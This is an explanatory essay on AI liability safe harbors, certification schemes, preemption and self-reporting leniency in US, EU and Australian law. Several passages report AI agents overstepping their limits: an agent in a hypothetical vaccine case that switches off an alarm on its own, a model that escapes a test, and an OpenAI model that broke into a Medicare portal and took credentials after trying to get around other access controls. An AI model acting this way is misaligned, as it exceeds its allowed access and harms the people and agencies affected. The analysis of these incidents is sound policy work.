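Utah has the most demanding standard of the states covered here, though it applies only to mental health chatbots. Under the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025), in force since May 2025, a supplier has an affirmative defense if it proves that it wrote a safety policy, filed it with the state, and was following all of it at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records, including on the underlying models and training data.

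The policy must describe 15 kinds of procedure. One is testing, before release and regularly afterward, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed human therapist. This comes close to an outcome standard, which is rare in AI law. But the supplier decides how to measure the risk, and the statute does not require anyone to approve the policy or check the tests when the supplier files it. The policy and tests might therefore get no real scrutiny until after someone has been hurt.

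In the enacted text, the defense applies only to actions under two subsections of Utah's professional licensing code, which deal with unlawful and unprofessional conduct such as practicing without a license. It does not cover violations of the chatbot law, though some summaries, including the National Law Review's, say it does. A supplier that sells users' conversations or hides advertisements in them breaks the chatbot law and can owe up to $2,500 per violation, however good its safety policy is.

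Utah's other provision uses the words "safe harbor" but has little to do with safety. Under the code section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 13-77-104* (2026), the state cannot bring an enforcement action under its AI disclosure rule if the system clearly discloses that it is AI both at the start of the interaction and throughout it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) presents the two times as alternatives, so a company that relied on it might disclose only at the start and wrongly think it was protected. In 2026 Utah also created a safe harbor for platforms with reasonable safeguards against fake intimate images, according to AI Law Wiki's *Utah Governor Signs Nine AI Bills* (2026).

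### California

California's law on frontier models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lets a developer follow a federal rule in place of a state one, but only for reporting incidents. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

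The substitution takes three steps. First, the office designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's, though it doesn't have to designate any. Second, the developer declares that it intends to comply through the federal document. Third, California then treats the developer as meeting the state's reporting rule to the extent that it meets the federal one. The federal document does not have to require reports to California, so the state could receive fewer incident reports directly.

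A developer that opts in to a designated federal standard violates California law if it fails to meet that standard, even if the standard is voluntary at the federal level. Suppose a designated federal guideline sets a 10-day deadline for reports, and a developer that has opted in reports on day 12. The developer has apparently broken California law, even though day 12 is within the state's own 15-day deadline. For large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, the penalty for failing to report can be up to $1 million.

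SB 53 offers nothing similar for its other duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It can owe the same penalty if it breaks its own rules, and the act gives it no protection for following them. The act also preserves every right and remedy under existing law, so a developer that meets every reporting duty could still be sued over an incident it reported.

### The European Union

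The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets broad requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. A high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 40 gives a developer that follows a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity, but only with the requirements that the standard covers. Following a standard on data quality, for example, would not protect a developer accused of poor human oversight.

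Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own conformity, so the presumption mainly helps them in a later dispute with a regulator. Developers of biometric systems get a more concrete benefit, because Article 43 lets the maker of a face recognition system assess its own conformity if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise it must go through an outside body. Article 82 still lets regulators order changes to a fully compliant system that endangers people's health, safety or rights.

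The presumption starts only when the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. By November 2025, nine months before the high-risk requirements were due to apply, the Commission had not done this for any AI Act standard. The European standards bodies had just adopted emergency measures to get the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Largely because of these delays, the Commission proposed postponing the requirements to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026, as Goodwin mentions. Tying the deadline to the standards makes sense, but slow committee work then postpones both the duties and the reward for meeting them.

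The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. The European Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice for these developers, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

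Under Articles 53 and 55, a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, and a signatory that ignores the Code's commitments has little to rely on. A developer that does not use the Code must show compliance by other adequate means. Signatories therefore know in advance what kind of evidence the Commission will accept, while Meta has to persuade the Commission that another approach is adequate.

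The Code can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 lets the Commission fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and requires it to consider commitments under the Code when setting the amount. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 7,500 times the maximum for a single violation in Texas. Even a modest discount could pay for a lot of safety work. Of the provisions here, the Code probably gives a large developer the strongest financial reason to follow a standard.

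### Do any of these laws block private lawsuits?

None of the American laws described here would stop the distributor in the vaccine case from bringing its $4 million suit. The Texas defense and Colorado's 2024 protections apply only to suits by the state attorney general, and Colorado's 2026 act expressly preserves product liability claims. California's act preserves existing remedies, and Utah's chatbot defense applies only under the state's licensing code.

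European victims also keep their claims. A new EU product liability directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that it was defective. Complying with the rules does not create a presumption that the product was free of defects, and compliance is a defense only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. American courts also give more weight to violating a safety statute than to complying with one.

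Two provisions affect private suits somewhat, but neither rewards a developer for following a standard. Colorado's 2026 act limits a developer's liability in state discrimination suits to uses that the developer intended, marketed, documented or otherwise provided for. In the scheduling example, the developer would have a good defense against the applicants' claims even if it had never supplied the required documentation. The Texas act bars anyone from using it as the basis for a private right of action. A developer could cite this against an injured person who argued that breaking the act was automatically negligent.

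The economic example suggests that laws like these will do little harm and little good. They will not lead a large developer to drop from high care to standard care, because it still faces the full cost of a lawsuit. But they give a small, judgment-proof developer little reason to start taking care, because the penalties they remove are mostly small. The larger European fines are an exception, though a fine based on turnover is smaller for a company with low sales. Legislatures may find it easier to waive penalties they have just created than to take away claims that injured people already have, as proposals such as California's SB 813 would have done.

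No developer appears to have invoked any of these provisions in a published court decision or an announced settlement. The laws are new, and Texas's has been in force for less than a year. Companies can also resolve violations during the 60-day cure period without a lawsuit. Colorado may provide the first useful figures. Its attorney general must report to legislators in January 2028 and January 2029 on how many actions the office has filed, how many cure periods it has offered, and how many companies failed to use them. The requirement expires at the start of 2030.

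## What became of proposals to shield certified developers from lawsuits?

No American state has given AI developers a general shield against private lawsuits in return for meeting a safety standard, though several legislators have tried. California's SB 813 offered something close to immunity when it was introduced in 2025, but it became law in September 2026 with only a one-sentence rule about evidence in its place. An Illinois bill would have protected developers from suits over catastrophes, but it stalled after OpenAI, its best-known supporter, disowned the protection.

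### Private regulators, and how to get developers to hire them

Much of the thinking behind these bills came from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In their plan, a government chooses the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators that can achieve them, and requires AI developers to hire one. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they cannot compete by tolerating more harm, because each must show the government that its methods achieve those outcomes or risk losing its license.

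One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is the risk that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would decide which red-teaming companies to license. The experts would first apply a general principle, such as requiring high confidence that the best available attacks could not get the model to help terrorists make dangerous toxins, and could add specific metrics later. Hadfield and Clark mainly hope to attract investment, since they think private companies would build better tools for overseeing AI than governments would.

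This plan needs no liability shield because developers must join. Dean Ball, who cites it as a major inspiration, made joining voluntary and therefore needed a reward. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission to license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It would lose the immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew the certificate.

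Because the shield covers only misuse, it would not protect the developer in the vaccine case, where the warehouse manager gave the agent an ordinary instruction and the agent switched off the alarm on its own. It would probably protect OpenAI, if certified, from the suit over the Florida State University shooting, unless the plaintiffs could prove gross negligence or worse. Ball would also keep developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as when a model escapes a test and defrauds strangers, and for breaking civil rights or consumer protection laws.

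Ball argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that nobody can sue the phone company because a caller committed fraud. In one thought experiment, humans are still apes until someone finds a spring whose water gives them intelligence, and Ball asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone does with it. A more practical complaint is that plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company involved instead of the most culpable one. Manus, an agent from a Chinese startup, ran partly on Anthropic's models, so a person harmed by a careless use of Manus might well sue Anthropic. Another complaint is that developers who release their models for anyone to download would be especially exposed, because a court could always find that a closed model would have allowed stronger safeguards.

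An AI developer trains its model to answer some requests and refuse others, whereas a phone company does not decide what callers hear, and this difference weakens the comparison with telephones. Ball also points out that phone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their example therefore supports combining a shield with strict oversight, and it is unclear how strict competing private bodies would be.

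To discourage lax certification, Ball's proposal lets the government revoke a private certifier's license if the certifier ignores violations and a developer it certified causes a major harm. Every developer it certified then loses protection, so each has a reason to avoid a certifier that approves its rivals' shoddy work. But there are only a few frontier developers, so revoking one license might expose half the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might be reluctant to do it. If the revocation applied only to later harms, the victims of the accident that prompted it would still have no claim.

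Ball also offers weaker versions. Immunity could apply only to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. For larger harms, developers would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Alternatively, developers could get a rebuttable presumption against every tort claim but no immunity, though Ball expects some would then decline to join. A threshold with no protection above it seems the safest of these for the public. In the earlier worked example, it would leave the large developer fully liable for a $10 billion accident, so it would still take high care. However, the small developer would have no new reason to take care.

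### California's SB 813

Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become one of the certifiers. The March 2025 version would have required the attorney general to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If one of them had certified a system by the time it caused harm, the defendant would have had an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

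This was much broader than Ball's scheme. It covered a developer's own carelessness as well as misuse by others, and it protected companies that used the system as well as those that built it. The defense was also unusually easy to prove. The vaccine developer would only have needed a certificate that was valid on the night the vaccines spoiled, rather than proof that it had followed a standard.

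The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the bill would bar the family from suing the company or the developer. Its only penalty would be for the certifier, which might lose its designation. The committee added that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers in certified systems, so that nobody could later show they had caused harm intentionally.

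The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, opposed giving developers the defense in this version. They argued that a company can already tell a jury that it followed a good standard, so the defense would make a difference mainly when the standard was bad. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, also opposed this version, but objected to what developers would have to do to get the defense. It thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers, and that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague. It also disliked the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies such as ISO.

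The victims' lawyers considered the shield excessive, but the companies' lobbyists did not think it was worth the trouble. The lobbyists may have held this view partly because companies feared that a voluntary certificate would become mandatory in practice, since juries might think a developer without one was careless.

Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had used reasonable care, and the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10 to 0. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the May 2025 text let a plaintiff overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. A presumption that weak adds little to ordinary negligence law, so the amendment removed nearly all of the shield. Appropriations staff still worried that the presumption would make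 trials more complex, at a cost of about $10,500 per court day.

The bill did not pass in 2025. That October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that a revised version would offer developers a different type of legal protection and that similar bills would follow in other states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. The revised version appeared in January 2026. It created a state commission on AI standards and renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability protection among its provisions. TechNet now complained that the plan "lacks clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

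In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a sentence about how courts should treat audits. The committee's list of opponents no longer included the Consumer Attorneys, but TechNet was still opposed and the Chamber wanted changes. Later amendments dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, which has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for IVOs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

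The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says that in a suit alleging that an AI system caused harm, the fact that someone performed an audit using a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." This is almost exactly the default rule in negligence cases, where compliance with a standard is evidence of care but not conclusive.

The clause could still have a small effect because it makes it harder for a judge to exclude an audit as irrelevant. That might help a developer in a strict product liability case, where some courts, such as Pennsylvania's, refuse to hear evidence of compliance. But the clause also covers unfavorable audits, so the distributor could cite one against the developer. Under a separate provision, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. This gives some reassurance to developers that never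 seek an audit, even though the bill was meant to reward those that do.

### Illinois's SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have protected developers only from claims over "critical harms", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either because someone used it to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because it acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

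Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had met two conditions. It had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release summarizing its risk assessments. The bill set no minimum for what the protocol had to achieve. The protocol had to describe "whether and how" the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer that used none could say so. Read literally, the bill also did not require a developer to keep following its protocol after release, when the harm would presumably happen.

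The bill would also treat a developer with a similar protocol as meeting these conditions if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed, or if it let a federal agency test its models under a suitable agreement. The bill did not require signatories to keep their commitments to qualify for the shield.

The thresholds would have produced strange results. Suppose a model helped terrorists make a chemical weapon that injured 99 people and did little property damage. The victims could sue the developer as usual. If the weapon injured one more person, none of the 100 could recover damages from the developer unless they proved intent or recklessness. Ball's threshold would instead protect developers for smaller harms and give them less protection, or none, for catastrophes. That makes more sense, because a developer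 has the most reason to prevent a disaster if it could lose everything it owns.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), which drew in part on earlier reporting by WIRED, the company argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills in New York and Rhode Island to make developers more liable, called its approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, also a law professor, said that fault typically doesn't matter when a company does something highly dangerous, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set a very low bar.

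In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to an account by the news site Transformer reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help harmonize state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept, because without the safe harbor the bill would have contained almost nothing to support. It required developers to publish the protocol and the report only if they wanted the shield.

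The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to hire independent auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third comprehensive state law on frontier safety, after California's and New York's. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the audits begin in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

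OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, both endorsed SB 315, which requires outside audits without giving developers any immunity. That weakens the political argument for a shield, which is that developers will accept audits only if they get something valuable in return. Smaller developers might be less willing, and SB 315 doesn't cover companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

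### The RISE Act

Sen. Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, the federal bill on AI tools for licensed professionals, in June 2025. To get immunity under the bill, a developer must publish the main instructions that govern the model's behavior and a model card, which describes how the developer trained and tested the model and where it tends to fail. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation and update it within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new kind of failure.

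The theory is that a doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses can guard against them and should be responsible for relying on it. This is reasonable for a radiologist who checks every scan. It is less convincing when the AI works faster than the doctor can check, or when the documentation gives only an average error rate, which reveals little about an unusual patient. The patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice, but a doctor who had used the tool sensibly would have a good defense, and the patient might then receive no compensation.

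The RISE Act also rewards honesty about a product's safety more than safety. A developer that accurately reported a poor error rate would get the same immunity as one that reported an excellent one, provided it wasn't reckless. Disclosure could still put pressure on the developer of the worse product, because professionals might avoid it. The bill would not cover cases where people ask a chatbot for medical or legal advice themselves, which may be where AI errors do the most unnoticed harm.

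| Proposal | What the developer must do | Claims covered | Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's scheme | Earn a certificate and pass yearly audits | Misuse by other people | Immunity, unless grossly negligent or worse | Influenced SB 813 |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Have the system certified | Injury and property damage | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct | Amended |
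| SB 813, May 2025 | Have the system certified | Injury and property damage | Weak rebuttable presumption | Did not pass in 2025 |
| SB 813, as enacted | Nothing, as audits are voluntary | Any harm from an AI system | An audit counts as evidence | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and a report | Catastrophes | Immunity, unless intentional or reckless | Stalled in committee |
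| RISE Act | Publish documentation and keep it current | Errors when licensed professionals use AI | Immunity, unless reckless or fraudulent | Not enacted |

### Proposals to make developers more liable

Other proposals would give injured people stronger claims. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill based on strict liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Sens. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Injured people and attorneys general could then sue a developer in federal court over a defective design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous product. In the vaccine case, the distributor would no longer have to persuade a judge that software counts as a product.

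The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It seems aimed at cases like an agent that disables an alarm and spoils another company's vaccines. Ball's scheme would also leave the developer liable in that case, since nobody misused the agent. A legislature could therefore combine the two ideas, protecting certified developers from claims over misuse while making them strictly liable for what their models do on their own. Mixed cases would be harder, such as when a user asks for something mildly improper and the agent goes much further.

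### How defenders of a shield answer the objections

The Judiciary Committee's main worry was that developers would do no more than certification required, because immunity would leave them little financial reason to look for new dangers. Ball answers that certifiers would demand more care than the law normally does, and that a grossly negligent developer would lose its protection. Freedman likewise told Axios that certified companies would create "less risk than the industry standard". If certifiers do set a demanding standard, this can work for a large developer, which in the worked example would accept such a standard in exchange for immunity.

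Certifiers may not be strict, since they earn fees from the developers they judge. Defenders point to Ball's proposal that developers lose protection collectively and to Hadfield and Clark's idea of licensing private regulators by their results. Results are a good test when accidents are common. For example, a government could compare crash rates among self-driving cars under different private regulators and drop the worst regulator. But careless and excellent certifiers of frontier models could both go years without a biological attack. For catastrophes, officials would have to judge the certifiers' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that private regulation was supposed to supply.

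Another objection is that a shield leaves injured people to bear the loss. A coalition of California consumer groups imagined a certified, armed drone accidentally bringing down a passenger plane, with the victims' families unable to sue its developer. Defenders can reply that lawsuits are an inefficient way to compensate people. Ball notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for people injured by vaccines. But that program pays victims from a fund, which Ball's scheme lacks. The victims could sue whoever misused the AI, but that person might be penniless, in prison or impossible to identify. A shield with a compensation fund would answer the objection much better than a shield alone.

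The Consumer Attorneys' argument that courts already take good standards into account is probably the hardest to answer. Ball replies that courts do so slowly and unpredictably. Most cases settle or are dismissed, so they produce few precedents, and juries sometimes award very different damages for similar injuries. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set back the whole American industry while it competes with China. Uncertainty does real harm, though it can also make developers more careful. A complete shield would reduce the uncertainty but also keep courts from deciding how much care certified developers owe the public. A rebuttable presumption that only strong evidence could overcome might be a better compromise, but no version of SB 813 included one.

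Strict liability has a weakness too, since it does little to influence developers who can't pay the damages they owe. Defenders of a shield can fairly claim that it would at least give some of these developers a reason to improve.

### Preemption as a bargaining chip

The relief developers most often seek from Congress is preemption of state AI laws. In an early attempt in 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws to a budget bill. The moratorium required nothing of developers in return, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered officials to recommend a national framework that would displace conflicting state laws. The Senate vote suggested that supporters of preemption would have to offer something in exchange, and the obvious offer was federal safety duties.

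The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, shows how demanding those duties could be. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a large frontier developer would have to hire a federally licensed IVO every six months. The IVO would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would check whether the developer was following the law and whether its safety practices were adequate. A developer that faces separate laws in California, New York and Illinois might accept these federal requirements if they replaced all three.

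A trade of this kind could improve safety, but only through the federal duties. Preemption protects every developer, including those that ignore the duties, so it gives none of them a reason to comply. In the worked example, if Congress abolished the lawsuits for everyone, taking no care would cost either developer nothing, while standard care would still cost $40 million. Both would take no care unless they expected federal officials to catch and punish them. But a shield limited to developers that took standard care led both to take it.

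The effect of preemption also depends on which state laws Congress displaces. Preempting California's reporting rules would leave the distributor's $4 million suit intact, but preempting state negligence law would end it, even if the developer had done no safety work. Congress could make preemption a reward by giving it only to developers that pass their federal audits. That would be complicated to administer, because a developer's obligations in every state could change with each audit.

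By early December 2026, the three major frontier AI proposals in Congress, including the SAFE AI Act draft, would have left stronger state laws in place, Transformer reported. They would have imposed new federal duties on developers without the relief developers had hoped for in exchange.

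## Should developers be protected when they report their own faults?

A developer that searches hard for faults in its own systems produces evidence that regulators and injured people can use against it. Governments can ease this problem by reducing the penalty for a fault that the developer finds, reports and fixes. Older schemes for American pilots and factories suggest that reducing penalties encourages reporting. But factories typically reported minor violations, and they were more likely to follow through when inspectors were watching them closely.

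### How testing can hurt the developer

In the vaccine case, the developer never tested whether its agent would disable an alarm. Suppose it had run the test, found that the agent disabled the alarm in one of 500 simulated shifts, and released the agent anyway because a fix would have taken three months. The distributor's lawyers could demand the results, and the claim would become much more serious, because releasing a product with a known fault can look reckless rather than just careless. Recklessness exposes a company to punitive damages in many states, and the company would also lose the immunity offered by bills such as the RISE Act.

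Existing law gives developers a little protection. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, but many courts let the plaintiff use the investigation that led to the repair. A company can run the investigation through its lawyers to keep communications with them confidential, but this doesn't hide the underlying facts, and it may keep the findings from engineers who need them.

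In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list four worries that could stop developers from reporting safety problems: legal liability, loss of trade secrets, damage to their reputation, and being exposed while competitors stay silent. A safe harbor addresses only the worry about legal liability. Kolt and colleagues add that a legal duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously.

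### OpenAI's delay in Australia

On June 18, 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into a Medicare statistics portal after it had trouble finding how much the Australian government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files and credentials. It did not reach individual patient records.

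Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. About 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and at least 29 passed afterward. The agency then added further delays, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

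According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Fear of liability is not part of this explanation, though few companies would admit to staying quiet for legal reasons. OpenAI had some cause for caution, since ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke Australian law.

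The extra weeks did not produce an accurate account. The September 10 email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement listed credentials among what it had retrieved. Meanwhile, the portal still had the flaw, which Services Australia confirmed on September 15, so a criminal could have found it too. A rough warning in August, corrected later, would have been much more useful.

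Australia now plans to make rapid incident reporting compulsory for frontier developers and to back its new safety standards with fines, ABC News reports. There would still be a case for leniency under a duty to report, because a developer that has missed the deadline, or that finds an old incident nobody else knows about, still has to decide whether to come forward.

### What a developer would have to do

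Two proposals for AI include protections of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability. Kolt and colleagues would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, but would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. They suggest modeling the protection on existing safe harbors in environmental and financial regulation, but do not set out its conditions.

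One environmental model is the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which dates from 1995 and took its main current form in 2000. A company that has broken an environmental rule must go through four steps:

1. **Search.** It finds the violation through an audit or a compliance system, and not through monitoring that a law or permit already required.
2. **Disclose.** It tells the agency within 21 days of having reason to believe that a violation may have occurred, and before the government or a plaintiff would probably have found it.
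3. **Correct.** It fixes the violation, usually within 60 days, repairs any damage, and takes steps to prevent a repeat.
4. **Cooperate.** It gives the agency the information it needs to check all this.

The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent danger, breaches of a court order or settlement, and repeat violations. If a company meets every condition, the EPA waives all of the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. If the company found the problem by luck rather than through a systematic search but meets every other condition, the EPA waives 75 percent of that part. The agency can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and injured people can still sue.

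OpenAI would have missed the EPA's deadline in the Medicare case. If the 21 days had started on August 12, the company would have had to report by September 2, eight days before it sent the email.

### How large the discount should be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that when a company confesses, the regulator should fine it slightly less than it would expect to pay by staying silent. Suppose an AI developer commits a violation that carries a $10 million fine, and the regulator has a 20 percent chance of discovering it. The developer would expect to pay $2 million by staying silent, so a $1.9 million fine for confessing gives it a reason to report. Breaking the rule remains almost as expensive as before, and the regulator saves the cost of an investigation.

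That calculation applies only if the developer already knows about the violation. If it must first spend $500,000 on a search, the reduced fine has to be below $1.5 million to make searching worthwhile. This is a good reason to give a larger discount to companies that search than to those that find a problem by chance, as the EPA does.

The chance of discovery matters even more. Outsiders can rarely see what an AI agent does during internal training. If the regulator had only a 1 percent chance of finding the violation, staying silent would cost the developer $100,000 on average. The developer would then not pay for a $500,000 search, even if the regulator waived the entire fine. Leniency is therefore a poor substitute for inspection. If the chance of discovery rose to 10 percent, silence would cost $1 million on average, and a large enough discount on the fine would make the search worthwhile.

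### The Texas defense

Texas requires much less than the EPA. The Texas Legislature created a defense for violations found through feedback or testing, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). To use it, a company does not have to tell the state about the violation or fix it by a deadline. The feedback can come from "a developer, deployer, or other person who believes a violation has occurred."

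The defense removes one reason to avoid testing. After receiving a complaint, the attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and a list of the system's known limitations. Without the defense, a company that had tested its product would hand over better evidence against itself than one that hadn't.

But the wording goes much further than this purpose requires. A customer is an "other person," so a customer's complaint could give the company a defense against the violation it describes. The attorney general's notice might also count as feedback. The defense applies to every action under the section, including requests for an injunction. Read literally, it could stop the state from getting a court order against a violation that the company had found and ignored. A court would probably resist these readings, but requiring the company to disclose and correct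 the violation would have avoided the problem.

### What pilots' reports show

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach a few weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a national reporting scheme, and in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could punish them.

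Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who breaks a rule can send NASA a report within 10 days. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report.

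Pilots and other aviation workers have filed more than two million reports, so many people can be candid even when their immunity is limited. The effect on accidents is harder to establish, because flying became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons, and the number of voluntary reports does not measure how often a problem occurs.

An AI version would be most useful for near misses. Before the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get around access controls at another Australian health agency, according to the statement Gibson quotes. Other developers could have learned from that attempt without anyone having to decide who was to blame. The Medicare breach might not qualify for protection under rules like the FAA's, which exclude crimes.

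Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. Kolt and colleagues accept that a description of a developer's tests may reveal which company ran them. They would give governments the developers' names and remove them only from the versions of the reports that go to competitors and outside experts.

### Do companies confess only to trivial faults?

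A company might disclose small violations to look responsible and keep regulators away from large ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found some support for this worry by comparing violations companies disclosed under the EPA's policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor by comparison, and often involved reporting or record-keeping failures rather than illegal pollution.

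This does not prove the companies were hiding anything, because careful companies may have few serious violations to disclose and the policy excludes the most harmful ones. A better test is whether companies behave differently after they disclose.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that had reported their own violations with similar facilities that had not. Regulators shifted their enforcement effort away from the facilities that reported, yet those facilities improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. This suggests that they were not just confessing to trivial violations to gain leniency. The study's main weakness is that facilities chose whether to report, so something else, such as a new manager who took pollution seriously, might have caused both the reporting and the improvement.

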